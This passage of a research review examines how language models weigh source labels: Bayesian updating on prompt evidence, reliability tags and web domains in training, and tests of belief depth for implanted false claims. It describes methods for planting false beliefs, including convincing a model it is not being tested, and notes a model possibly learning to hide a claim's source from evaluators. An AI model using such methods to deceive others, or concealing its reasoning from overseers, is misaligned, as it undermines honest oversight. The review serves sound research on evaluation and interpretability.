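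This result is compatible with Kawada and Kellis's finding that models moved too far towards reported answers. A model can give too little weight both to its prior and to indirect evidence, and a remark about reading habits is much less direct than a calculator's answer. Imran and colleagues also suspect that the low slope is related to the evidence sentences being much less probable than the names. They did not test source labels, and they acknowledge that token probabilities may be a poor proxy for the beliefs a model would act on.

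*From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) measured stated confidence as well as token probability in two older commercial models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o. Good evidence raised confidence, as it should. Irrelevant evidence should have left it unchanged, but on science questions GPT-3.5-turbo's stated confidence fell from 85% to 71% and its accuracy from 67% to 53%. False evidence on maths problems raised the same model's confidence from 74% to 93%, while its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3%.

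When the evidence presented the correct answer as a guess or a vague memory, GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy on science questions rose from 67% to 85%, but its stated confidence fell slightly. The model seems to have used the answer while reporting the doubt that came with it.

Models also stated more confidence when the evidence came from an authoritative source than from an anonymous post, although both versions contained the correct answer. Token probability didn't reliably show this effect, and accuracy was sometimes higher with the anonymous source. Kim and colleagues had a language model write each version, so the versions may have differed in more than their source.

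Other researchers have extended these tests to conversations and games. *BASIL* (2025) measures sycophancy by asking a model for its prior and for how likely the evidence would be under each possibility. It then compares the model's final probability with the one Bayes' rule gives from those answers. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), models updated their beliefs about an opponent less and less consistently as a game went on.

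The problem persists in newer models. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update on evidence in a prompt. It also concludes that current models could make complex updates with suitable tools. A developer who knows a source's reliability could therefore have a program calculate the new odds, though the program would still need a sensible prior and an estimate of how the source's errors are distributed.

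## Do labels in training data change what models learn?

Unlike a label in a prompt, a label in a training document has its effect during training and is usually absent when someone asks about the claim. Suppose a model trains on a page that reads "According to an unreliable blog, the Orvale Bridge opened in 1931". Training adjusts the model's parameters to make each token more probable given the tokens before it, so "1931" becomes more probable after the words that precede it. A user who later asks when the bridge opened won't mention the blog, so the answer depends on how much of that change carries over to a question without the label.

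This procedure trains the model to predict the page's text whether or not it is true, so nothing directly penalises learning a false claim. A warning can help only by changing how the model stores the claim or when the model uses it. Otherwise, the model could remember the claim without connecting it to the warning, much as Hovland and Weiss's students seemed to remember claims without connecting them to their source. The risk also matters for synthetic document finetuning, which implants chosen claims through training documents.

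### Random strings that mark useful definitions

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2024, first released in 2023), Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues showed that a label can change later learning even if it starts out meaningless. They finetuned Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on facts about 4,000 famous people whose names they had replaced with aliases such as "xyz". Separate training documents, called definitions, each began with a tag, a random string of six characters, and linked an alias to a name.

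The table shows the two stages of training, with made-up tags.

| Stage | Definition | Question and answer in training | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | zupkra xyz Cleopatra | What did xyz do? Queen | Always, for this tag |
| First | mowfil abc Socrates | Where did abc live? The UK | Never, for this tag |
| Second | zupkra bgn Darwin | None | – |
| Second | mowfil qwe Curie | None | – |

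The researchers then asked the models about the aliases from the second stage, with no definition or tag in the prompt. A model that said qwe was a scientist, for example, had used the definition of qwe as Curie. Models used the new definitions more when those definitions carried the tag that had been reliable in the first stage. The researchers describe the differences as small but significant. They repeated the main experiment 20 times with new tags and aliases, so the particular strings can't explain the result.

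The model predicted the text of both kinds of definition almost equally well in training. The tag therefore changed how much the model used a definition to answer other questions, rather than how well it learned the words. The second stage contained no questions, so favouring one tag did not improve the model's predictions during that stage. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the effect *implicit meta-learning* because the first stage changed how the model learned from the second.

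Another experiment varied how often the definitions with each tag were right. When this was half the time for both tags, the tag made no difference. When definitions with the reliable tag were right 95% of the time and those with the unreliable tag 5%, the model relied more on wrong definitions with the reliable tag than on right definitions with the unreliable one. It did so even though the questions and answers in its training contradicted those wrong definitions. A model may therefore also accept the rare errors of a source that is nearly always right.

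A third tag, which first appeared in the second stage, came closest to a blind condition. When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, models did better on definitions with this new tag than on those with the reliable tag. So the first stage may have mainly taught models to ignore definitions with the unreliable tag. But when the researchers combined the two stages into one, models did better with the reliable tag than with the new one, and the researchers could not explain the discrepancy.

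The effect became noticeable at about one billion parameters and grew with model size. It also appeared in a small transformer trained from scratch on number puzzles and in an image classifier, so it does not depend on pretraining on language. Word order does matter, since on direct questions about names the effect appeared only when the name came last in the definition. This fits other evidence that a model trained on "A is B" often can't infer that B is A.

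One variation skipped the first stage and replaced the two tags with ordinary truth markers, "is" and "is not". The model used the "is" definitions more than the "is not" definitions when asked for a name, but not when asked about attributes such as nationality. The random tags had affected answers to both kinds of question, so a plain English denial had a less consistent effect than a meaningless string whose reliability the model had learned from examples.

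The model used tags better when they were in the prompt than when it had seen them earlier in training. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues put each definition directly before its question, the model learned to rely on definitions with the reliable tag and ignore the others.

### How a tag could change learning

One proposed mechanism concerns *gradients*. The gradient for a piece of text is the direction in which training on it would change the parameters. If a definition and the answer to a related question have similar gradients, then learning the definition also makes the answer more probable. The researchers measured the similarity with a cosine:

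alignment = cos(gradient of definition, gradient of question and answer)

Gradient alignment is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. After the first stage, before the model had seen any of the new definitions, alignment was higher for definitions with the reliable tag. The squared distance between gradients was about the same or even larger for these definitions, probably because their gradients were larger.

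It's less clear why the gradients become aligned. One possible reason is that training on small batches tends to favour parameters for which different batches produce similar gradients. The tag's effect shrank with larger batches, as expected if this is the cause, but accuracy on everything else also fell, so the test is inconclusive.

Alternatively, the model may store definitions with different tags differently and learn to retrieve only one kind. If it checked the tag while answering, its activations should show which tag the definition had carried. A probe trained to read the tag from the activations failed for the standard word order, although the tag still affected the answers. The model therefore probably doesn't look up the tag and use it to determine whether to rely on the definition, but it could still have learned to retrieve only from where it stores reliable definitions.

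*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes the result as an inference about the source. If a source's statements keep agreeing with other documents, its reliability would explain the agreement. This description fits the pattern well but does not explain how training produces it.

### Why tracking truth helps a model predict text

Ordinary training text rarely comes with reliability tags, but one false statement may be a clue that others are nearby. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones. A page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to say that the Earth is flat. A model that recognises the first claim as false can better predict the second.

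In a set of 2,913 news articles, false mentions of events tended to appear in the same articles. Annotators had marked the event in each of 71,274 mentions as certainly true or certainly false, and only 2.09% were false. Two mentions from the same article were both false 0.090% of the time, compared with the 0.044% expected if false mentions were scattered at random. Finding one false mention therefore raises the chance that another mention in the article is false from about 2.1% to 4.3%. The share of false mentions also varied 23% more between articles than chance would predict.

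This is weak evidence about falsehoods, because such labels record whether a text presents an event as having happened. "The bridge did not collapse" presents the collapse as not having happened, but the sentence may well be true. The figures could therefore reflect a clustering of denials, rather than errors, in news articles.

To see what clustering would do to a model, Ravfogel and colleagues trained tiny transformers on sequences of four tokens, such as a bridge, its opening year, a library and its opening year. With probability ρ, both years are correct. Otherwise, both are random. A model that works out from the first year which kind of sequence it is reading can predict the second year better. With many possible years, the saving in bits is:

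H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

The saving is a full bit when half the sequences are true, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are. With 99% true sequences, the model memorised the correct pairs within 1,000 batches of training. After about 7,500 batches, even this small saving led it to represent true and false sequences differently, and it began to give the correct second year a lower probability when the first was wrong. In this version of the experiment, the distinction did not emerge when every sequence was true.

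The simplest model does this by subtracting the year it has just read from the year it associates with the bridge. If the two match, much of the internal signal cancels out and the remaining vector is short. The next step rescales every vector to the same length, which amplifies what is left, including the prediction for the library. If the years don't match, the vector is longer, so the rescaling shrinks that prediction and the model is less confident.

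Larger models' behavior fits the hypothesis. In Llama-3-8B, the correct answer to a factual prompt was 4.55 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. The model may have inferred that the text was unreliable, or it may have just continued a pattern of wrong answers.

In the toy model, the first claim reveals whether the sequence is reliable, but too late to help predict that claim. A label at the top of the page would provide this information earlier, reducing the prediction loss on the first claim by another H(ρ) bits. Training to predict text should therefore teach a model which labels go with accurate pages.

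Labeling inaccurate pages doesn't necessarily make the model forget what they say. The toy falsehoods are random, so they contain no consistent claim to remember, but real falsehoods recur. A model can predict web text better if it learns both that the Earth is round and that certain sites call it flat. The label helps keep later answers accurate only if the model still distinguishes the fact from those sites' claim when no site is named.

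### Web domains in pretraining

Developers already have a label for most training text, the web address it came from. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, give an early argument for using it. They trained models on biographies of invented people and estimated how much each model had stored about them. In some runs, seven-eighths of the text was junk biographies of 100 million other invented people, who each appeared too rarely for the model to learn anything about them. They then added a special token to the start of every useful biography.

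| Training text | Times each useful fact appeared | Useful knowledge stored, relative to no junk |
|---|---|---|
| No junk | 100 | 1 |
| Seven-eighths junk | 100 | about 1/20 |
| Seven-eighths junk, useful text marked | 100 | about 1/2 |
| Seven-eighths junk | 300 | about 1/3 |
| Seven-eighths junk, useful text marked | 300 | about 1 |

Allen-Zhu and Li compare the token to writing Wikipedia's domain name before each of its paragraphs, and conclude that models can detect on their own which domains are worth learning from. Their experiment supports this only for domains that are worth learning from because they repeat facts often enough to learn. It did not test whether models can detect which domains are accurate, since the useful biographies and the junk were both invented.

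In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) trained models on real web pages. They put each page's domain before its text for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests. The same model trained on the same amount of text without domains averaged 55.7%, and it needed 50% more text to reach 56.7%.

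Replacing each domain name with a fixed random string gave the same score of 56.7%, so the labels only needed to show which pages came from the same place. Gao and colleagues suggest two explanations that they did not test. The model may learn to prioritise useful sources, or it may organise what it learns more clearly without learning which sources are good. The result with random strings doesn't show which explanation is right, because the tags in the experiment with aliases were also random and still came to signal reliability.

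Domains in the prompt also affected the trained model's answers. On a test of common sense, it scored 54.7% with no domain, 60.9% after the domain of FactMonster, a trivia site, and 53.6% after that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. Part of the gain from FactMonster probably comes from its format, since both the site and the test are full of short questions and answers.

### Labels that grade a document's quality

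A quality score is closer to a credibility label than a web address is. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) compared the two in models with 1.5 billion parameters. Full web addresses let a model match ordinary training with 40% less text, but scores for educational value gave no benefit, and adding them to the addresses removed the gain. The addresses helped only when the test prompt included five worked examples, which agrees with Higuchi and colleagues' (2025) finding that such labels need a long prompt to help. Fan and colleagues failed to reproduce Gao and colleagues' gain from removing the labels for the last 10% of training, although they used different data and tests.

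Some of the same researchers later revised the conclusion about quality in *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025). The original quality scores had only three levels, because the dataset excluded pages that scored below 3 out of 5. *Beyond URLs* used the unrounded scores, which were at least ten times finer, and also tried placing labels after the text. The table gives average scores on nine tests. Ordinary training averaged 46.7%.

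| Label | Before the text | After the text |
|---|---|---|
| Full web address | 47.7% | 46.8% |
| Quality score, three levels | 46.6% | 47.1% |
| Quality score, fine | 47.3% | 46.8% |

When a label comes after the text, the model can't use it to predict the text, but it does have to predict the label. Predicting the label seems to teach the model something about judging pages, at least when the label is as simple as a three-level score. Each gain is about one percentage point or less. The scores also come from a classifier that imitates another language model's ratings of how educational a page is, so a page can score well and still be wrong.

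### When the label is missing later

A model can also come to depend on labels. When Gao and colleagues kept the domain labels throughout training and then tested the model without them, its average score fell to 50.3%, well below the score from ordinary training.

Yu, Kaushik and Thompson (2026), in *Representing expertise accelerates learning from pedagogical interaction data*, trained transformers on routes across a grid where some squares carried a penalty. Experts avoided these squares, while novices walked into them until an expert stepped in. In some datasets, a token marked which kind of agent was moving. When only 500 of the 100,000 training routes came from experts alone, models trained without tokens almost never found the best route. Models trained with tokens found it 30% of the time if the prompt included the expert token, but failed completely if it didn't.

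Leaving some tokens out of the training data partly fixed this failure. Without a token in the prompt, Yu and colleagues' models then did about as well as the share of expert routes in the data would suggest. The large gain still appeared only when the user asked for an expert.

Unlike the token on the grid, the tags on Krasheninnikov and colleagues' definitions influenced answers to questions that contained no tag. The design of the training data probably explains the difference. In their first stage, the model was trained to answer untagged questions about tagged definitions, so it could learn which definitions to use in its answers. On the grid, the token came directly before the behaviour it predicted, and the model learned to produce that behaviour only after the token.

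Most models have trained on text without source labels. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy, argues that these models must therefore tell sources apart mainly by superficial features of style. It proposes training with labels, but notes that the models trained this way were small and lacked modern finetuning. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a much larger model trained with labels. Its developers put the content type, language, domain and source before each training text, and say this makes training faster and more efficient. The experiment that replaced domain names with random strings suggests that a model can gain this efficiency without learning which sources are accurate.

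## Does a model that accepts a labelled claim believe it?

A model that reads the works department's report and then says the Orvale Bridge opened in 1931 has accepted the claim, at least for that conversation. If it believed the date, it would also doubt the photograph said to show cars crossing the bridge in 1928, and it would stand by its answer when challenged. Researchers have built tests of this kind for language models, and models tend to pass some and fail others on claims they have only read in the prompt.

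### What belief would require

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that a language model could have beliefs even if it is trained only to predict text. They say critics who deny this confuse the goal of training with the way a model achieves it. Evolution favoured people who reproduced, but people still keep track of the truth in many areas because this helps them survive and reproduce. A model might likewise keep track of what is true because this helps it predict text, as Ravfogel and colleagues' tiny transformers did.

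The usual ways of finding out what someone believes don't work well on models. An economist can pay people for accurate forecasts so that honest answers earn the most, but a model can't receive the money. Researchers can, however, read and alter every number inside a model. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore set four requirements for an internal signal to count as a belief, which a signal can meet to varying degrees.

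| Requirement | What the signal must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Separate true from false on matters the model should know | It marks "Paris is in France" as true |
| Coherence | Agree across reworded and logically related claims | If it marks "the bridge opened in 1931" as true, it marks the denial as false |
| Uniformity | Work the same way across subjects | The same signal serves for bridges and for arithmetic |
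| Use | Affect what the model writes | Reversing the signal for "umbrellas help keep people dry" makes its advice for a rainy day worse |

The accuracy requirement applies to the signal as a whole, so a model can still have false beliefs. If a signal is accurate for most well-known facts and also marks the claim that the bridge opened in 1931 as true, the model can believe that claim even if the bridge opened in 1934.

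None of the requirements is enough alone. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined *probes*, simple classifiers trained to read a property such as truth from a model's internal activations. Some probes were more than 80% accurate on common facts. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, so the probes had learned something other than truth. Coherence is also easy to satisfy by accident, because a signal for "most Westerners believe this" would be nearly as consistent as a signal for truth.

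These requirements describe a model at a single moment. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how long a belief must last, and allow that a prompt could give a model short-term beliefs. So a model could still believe a labelled claim even though the label's effect disappears when the conversation ends.

### Playing a character who believes

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, instead describe this behaviour as role play. In their view, a chatbot plays a character, such as a helpful assistant, and the character can have beliefs but the model itself has none. If a model trained before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup says that France are the champions, then on this view it is playing an honest person who answers as if it were 2018.

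One proposed way to tell different kinds of false answer apart is to ask the same question several times. A model that is making things up will give varied answers, while one playing an honest but misinformed character will keep giving the same answer. A model playing a deceiver may also repeat itself, but its answer should depend on what the listener already knows.

Asking the same question again reveals little about whether a model believes a labelled claim. A model with 1931 in its prompt will probably answer 1931 every time, whether it accepts the date or is just going along with it. Changing the audience is more informative. Shapira and colleagues compared answers meant for a user with answers meant for a private grader, and found some evidence that the model wasn't just pretending for the user.

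Shanahan and colleagues describe models before any finetuning and say it is unclear how well their account fits models with further training. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) adds that belief in its fullest sense includes the ability to check one's words against the world and correct them. A simple chatbot can't do this, so little distinguishes its role-play from sincerity. A model that can look up the bridge's records comes closer to believing in this sense.

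Even if a model is always playing a character, which no test of its answers can rule out, tests can show whether it treats a labelled claim like the character's other beliefs or like a temporary pretence.

### Measuring belief depth

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) use the term *belief depth* for how closely an implanted claim resembles knowledge a model acquired in ordinary training. They measure whether the model uses the claim in other reasoning, maintains it when challenged, and represents it internally like a true statement.

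They gave Llama 3.3 70B 24 false claims, one at a time, by three methods:

- **Prompting.** Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions that come before the conversation), and the researchers used the one that worked best.
- **Mechanistic editing.** An algorithm called AlphaEdit changed the parameters that link two ideas, so that the best temperature for baking a cake became 450°F instead of 350°F.
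- **Synthetic document finetuning.** The researchers trained the model further on 40,000 generated articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated the claim as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

The claims also varied in plausibility. The most plausible concerned events after the model's training data ended. Others were false versions of earlier events or subtle technical errors. The least plausible, which Slocum and colleagues call *egregious*, contradicted basic knowledge. One example is the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

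Three tasks tested whether a model used the cake claim: writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The budget depends on the claim only indirectly, because hotter ovens wear out sooner.

They then challenged the claims in three tests. One prompt told the model that it had just been finetuned on something false and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles. Another asked it to find the errors in a text that repeated the claim. In the third, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the claim over four turns.

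| Test | Prompting | Mechanistic editing | Synthetic document finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use in other tasks and reasoning | Mostly passes | Mostly fails | Mostly passes |
| Survival under challenge | Mostly fails | Mostly fails | Passes, except for some egregious claims |
| Standard truth probe | Mostly reads the claim as true | Performs poorly | Mostly reads the claim as true |
| Probe trained to detect implanted claims | Mostly detected | Mostly detected | The most plausible claims escape detection |

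The first two rows are the most relevant to labels. A prompt could get a model to reason from a false claim through several steps, but the model often abandoned the claim when someone questioned it. Correct inferences from a claim are therefore weak evidence that the model believes it, since an actor or a student working through a hypothetical can make them too.

To check whether the finetuned models were also just acting, Slocum and colleagues told an ordinary model to pretend that the false claims were true. It did well on direct questions but poorly when also told to scrutinise its reasoning. The finetuned models did well on both, so they did not behave like a model told to pretend. The prompted models behaved more like one.

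More reasoning didn't undo the finetuning either. Given up to 1,200 tokens to think critically, a finetuned Qwen3-32B changed its position partway through in 10% of cases or fewer. In one example, it described 350°F as common advice but still chose 450°F.

Even a finetuned belief can be inconsistent. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to critique a text that stated it. In Herrmann and Levinstein's terms, the model uses the claim but is not fully coherent about it.

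Two results suggest why a single sentence in a prompt would have a shallower effect. Models trained on paraphrases of one text answered direct questions roughly as well as models trained on varied documents, but they used the claim much less in indirect reasoning. The model's prior also mattered, since the probability the original model assigned to the false answer explained about 60% of the variation between claims on most tests.

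### What the probes add

For the standard truth probe, Slocum and colleagues trained a classifier on the model's activations for 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions. They then tested the classifier on statements such as "cakes bake at 350°F" and "cakes bake at 450°F". An implanted claim passed only if the probe classified the false statement as true and the true one as false.

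The truth probe usually classified claims given in the prompt as true, but models dropped many of those claims when challenged. A probe can therefore classify a claim as true when the model is only weakly committed to it, perhaps because the probe's output depends partly on how the prompt frames the claim.

The stricter probe looked for any consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and truths. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, and also used 20 true facts they had not implanted. They trained the probe on 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the one left out. After synthetic document finetuning, the probe missed all the false claims about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events, but it caught most of the other false claims.

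A model may believe an implanted claim even if a probe can detect that it was implanted. The synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, and the probe may have picked up on traces of that style. But the probe also relied on a feature that responds to hypothetical scenarios, which suggests that the model may represent some implanted claims partly as suppositions.

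### When the training documents carry a warning

Slocum and colleagues also tested labels on the training documents themselves. They put a notice at the top of every synthetic document saying that the document was meant to make language models believe something false. In another version, a longer notice also pointed out which parts were false. In a third, the notice called the text "a fake document from Makebelievistan".

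None of these warnings had much effect, except on egregious claims. The model could recognise the warning when asked whether a document was trustworthy, but it still learned the claim. Krasheninnikov and colleagues did find that models relied less on definitions with an unreliable tag, but those models had already trained on thousands of examples in which that tag went with wrong definitions. The plain English warnings came with no such examples, so the model may not have learned to connect them with how it should answer later.

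Belief was also about the same whether the documents cited famous people and institutions, invented ones or none at all. Replacing technical language with everyday language reduced belief on some tests, but that change also made the documents more generic.

One kind of label did prevent the model from learning the claims. The researchers trained the model on conversations whose system prompt said the claims were false and told it to pretend they were true. When they removed the prompt after training, the model no longer endorsed the claims. They suggest that training changed how the model played a role but not how it ordinarily answered. The same instruction was less effective when placed at the top of documents.

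### Training a model to accept a tag

Synthetic document finetuning requires new training for each claim or set of claims. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model that would believe any statement inside a "facts" tag in its system prompt. They want to use such models in safety tests, for example by convincing a model that it isn't being tested, but their first trials showed no clear benefit.

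The researchers started with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and generated several hundred documents for each of many false facts. Each training example began with one fact in the tag, followed by a document that assumed it was true. The model learned to predict the document but not the tag. The researchers also included true facts, so that the tag would not become a sign of falsehood. They added ordinary questions with an empty or irrelevant tag as well.

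They then put new false facts in the tag and measured the *belief rate*, the share of responses that act on the fact without citing the tag or prompt as its source. A response failed if the model wrote "the provided facts state", even if only in its reasoning. On simple questions, the belief rate was 0.09 for the untrained model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. Between 100 and 10,000 facts, each tenfold increase added about 10 percentage points.

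Some of the trained models' answers look a lot like belief. Given a tagged claim that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995, the Qwen model wrote in its reasoning, "I remember that Apple was founded in 1995", and calculated the company's age from that date. When a user pointed out that Apple's own history page says the company began in Cupertino in 1976, OLMo-2-7B, trained in the same way, made up a 2006 rebranding campaign to explain the confusion.

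The trained Qwen model came close to models finetuned on a single fact when it had to work out consequences or make estimates. On practical tasks it cited the prompt more often, and it abandoned the facts more easily when challenged. It also tended to cite the prompt for events after its training data ended, which was sensible because it had no other information about them.

### Reading falsity words inside the model

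A model might learn to act on the tag while still registering that the fact is false. To look for signs of this, Sutradhar and Roger used a *Jacobian lens*, which estimates the words that an activation in a middle layer is pushing the model towards. For the activation h at layer l, it calculates:

word scores = U(J_l × h)

J_l is a matrix that estimates how a change at layer l would affect the final layer. U is the model's last step, which turns the final layer into a score for every token. The researchers counted how many of the ten highest-scoring tokens were words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken", in English or Chinese, and averaged this count over layers 16 to 28 and over facts.

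The table shows the result just after the model has read the tag, before the user's question.

| Model | Fact in the tag | Falsity words among the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Finetuned on one false fact | That fact | 0.006 |
| Finetuned on one false fact | A false fact from another model's training | 0.324 |
| Trained on the tag | False | 0.013 |
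| Trained on the tag | True | 0.010 |

In the original model, a false fact produced about one falsity word for every two layers. After training on the tag, a false fact produced hardly more falsity words than a true one. A model finetuned on a single fact showed the same drop, but only for that fact, so the lens could still detect other falsehoods after finetuning.

A model that had stopped checking what the tag said would also produce a low count, so a missing falsity signal isn't a signal of truth. Training also reduced the count for simple false statements placed in the system prompt without a tag, from 1.74 in the original model to between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained ones. Some of the drop inside the tag may therefore reflect a general loss of scepticism about system prompts rather than acceptance of particular facts. The researchers got similar results when they fitted a new lens to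 each trained model, so an outdated lens probably doesn't explain the drop.

### Holding a fact under pressure

Sutradhar and Roger compared the lens readings with a push-back test on 80 facts. In the test, a user asks whether the fact in the tag is accurate, then says it contradicts reliable sources, and finally claims to have checked authoritative references and tells the model to correct itself. The model passes only if it asserts the fact at the start and after both objections.

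The original model passed in 0.6% of conversations. The model trained on the tag passed in 47%, and a version with an extra stage of training passed in 55%. Passing required the model to endorse the fact from the start, so the original model may have rejected most of the facts in its first reply rather than given in to pressure later.

Models with a weaker internal falsity signal were more resistant. Within the model without the additional training, however, the lens reading did not predict which facts survived (correlation 0.03, 95% interval −0.20 to 0.26). In the version with that training, the correlation was −0.37, so facts with a stronger falsity signal were less likely to survive. The lens reading is therefore somewhat related to behaviour, but it isn't a reliable measure of belief in a single fact.

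### How far to trust the belief rate

The extra stage of training rewarded the model for acting on the tagged fact without mentioning the tag, which is almost exactly what the belief rate measures. Sutradhar and Roger warn that the model may have learned to hide the source without believing the fact any more than before. The figure of 0.86 comes from before this stage, but it could have a milder version of the same problem, because the training documents never mentioned the tag and so also taught the model to write without mentioning it.

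The new facts in the main test came from the same generator as the training facts, so the model may have learned something about their style. But the rate also rose on false claims from two public datasets, from about 0.16 after 100 training facts to about 0.6 after 4,000. This was lower than the rate on the researchers' own test facts, which was about 0.76 after 4,000 training facts.

Results from a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, are less encouraging. After training on 1,000 or 4,000 facts, it acted on the tagged fact about 90% of the time, but it acted on the fact without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time. Sutradhar and Roger conclude that this model was mostly following the tag. They also expect more capable models to be better at noticing conflicts with what they know. Slocum and colleagues found that finetuning on one claim at a time worked at least as well in larger models as in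 smaller ones, so the difficulty may be specific to the tag.

Implanting a false belief in a model can also make it more credulous about other things. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether invented things, such as the "Ondari River", were real. The original Qwen3-8B gave an average probability of less than 1% that they were. Models finetuned on a single false fact gave 34%, and the model trained on the tag gave 12%. All three were about equally confident that real things were real.

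### What this means for ordinary labels

Most models have not been trained to believe what a government office or an expert says in a prompt, so Qwen3-8B without such training is a better guide to how they behave than a version with it. In one test, the model was given false facts in a tag called "facts", which is a truth marker like "it is true that". It acted on them in 30% of its responses, but only 8% of all responses did so without citing the prompt.

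Its internal readings also suggest that the marker had a weak effect. For simple false statements in the system prompt, the count of falsity words was 1.74 without the "facts" tag and 1.46 with it, a fall of about 16%. So when a label gets an untrained model to accept a claim that contradicts its knowledge, the most likely explanation is compliance or shallow, temporary acceptance. Slocum and colleagues' results with prompted models also support this explanation, even though their prompts were far more persuasive than an ordinary label.

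Citing a source is compatible with belief in the ordinary sense, however. Someone who says "According to the works department, the bridge opened in 1931" may be sure of the date. Sutradhar and Roger penalised such answers because they wanted the model to treat the fact as its own knowledge. Answers that cite a source are usually more helpful to users, who can then judge the source.

Dropping a claim when challenged is also ambiguous evidence about belief when a model knows nothing else about the subject. Suppose a source that is right 90% of the time has moved a model from even odds to 9 to 1 in favour of 1931 over 1934. If an independent and equally reliable source then reports 1934, the odds should return to even. A model that stayed confident in 1931 would be giving the second source too little weight, so a model that dropped the date could still have believed it until then.

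Most of the false facts in these experiments contradicted something the model already knew, so they are weaker evidence about unfamiliar claims like the opening date of the Orvale Bridge. A model may well form a provisional belief about such a claim, and a fair test would measure whether the belief is as firm as the source deserves. Researchers could credit the date to a works department in one conversation and to a stranger in another, then ask about the 1928 photograph without mentioning either source. If the model believes the date because of who reported it, it should doubt the photograph more when the date came from the department. It should also be slower to abandon the department's date when a user objects without giving a reason.

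## Do a model's internal signals of truth follow the framing?

Framing can change a truth probe's output without producing a firm belief, as Slocum and colleagues showed with prompted models. How to interpret such a change depends on what the probe has learned to measure, which depends on the examples researchers trained it on.

### How to train a truth probe

As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, called *activations*. To train a truth probe, researchers give the model statements they know to be true or false, record the activations at one layer and look for a direction that separates the two groups. The simplest method is a subtraction:

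w = average activation for true statements − average activation for false statements

The score of a new activation x is w · x, the sum of each number in x times the matching number in w. If the two groups lie on opposite sides of zero, a positive score counts as true. Logistic regression, another common method, finds the w whose scores best predict the labels.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers. The first depends on whether a claim is true, and the second on whether the prompt calls for the answer "true". In ordinary prompts the two always agree, so true claims give (1, 2) and false ones give (−1, −2). Subtracting the false activation from the true one gives the probe w = (2, 4), which classifies all of these claims correctly.

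Now suppose the prompt says that it is opposite day and asks for reversed answers, which changes the sign of the second number.

| Claim | Prompt | Activation | Score, probe trained on ordinary prompts | Score, probe trained on both prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Ordinary | (1, 2) | 10 | 2 |
| False | Ordinary | (−1, −2) | −10 | −2 |
| True | Opposite day | (1, −2) | −6 | 2 |
| False | Opposite day | (−1, 2) | 6 | −2 |

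The probe trained on ordinary prompts gets every opposite-day claim wrong, even though the first number separates true from false just as well as before. Training on both kinds of prompt averages out the second number and gives w = (2, 0), which classifies all four cases correctly.

### Reading a signal and using it

An accurate probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information the probe detects. If the later layers used only the second number, a probe could still read truth perfectly from the first, even though the first had no effect on the answer. Researchers test whether the model uses this information by *steering*, which means adding a multiple of w to the activations and checking whether the output changes.

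In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) ran this test on 16 open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They cut off sentences before the decisive word, as in "The city of Riga is in", and pushed the activation towards or away from "true". A strong push can change the probability of every word, so they subtracted the effect on a random word from the effect on the correct one. The remaining effect was 0.155 standard deviations for the direction found by simple subtraction and 0.439 for the one found by their own probe. An existing probe that allows for negation reached 0.411 but transferred poorly to new subjects, so a direction can influence answers without being a general signal of truth.

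Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad mainly criticize ordinary probes for how they handle claims the model knows nothing about. Their test statements covered cities, medicines and word meanings, in plain and negated forms, and some used invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently classified these invented claims as true or false. They instead trained separate probes for "true", "false" and "neither" that search every token of a statement rather than only the last. The combined probe was more accurate and transferred better. Its "true" and "false" directions weren't opposites, and by one measure they spanned 1.93 dimensions, where a single axis would give 1.

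The claim that the Orvale Bridge opened in 1931 belongs in the "neither" class until the prompt supplies some evidence. A two-way probe would still score it, and a change in that score after adding a government label might mean very little. The study tested single statements without varying the context, so it doesn't show whether a label would move an unfamiliar claim from "neither" to "true".

### Three explanations for a flipped signal

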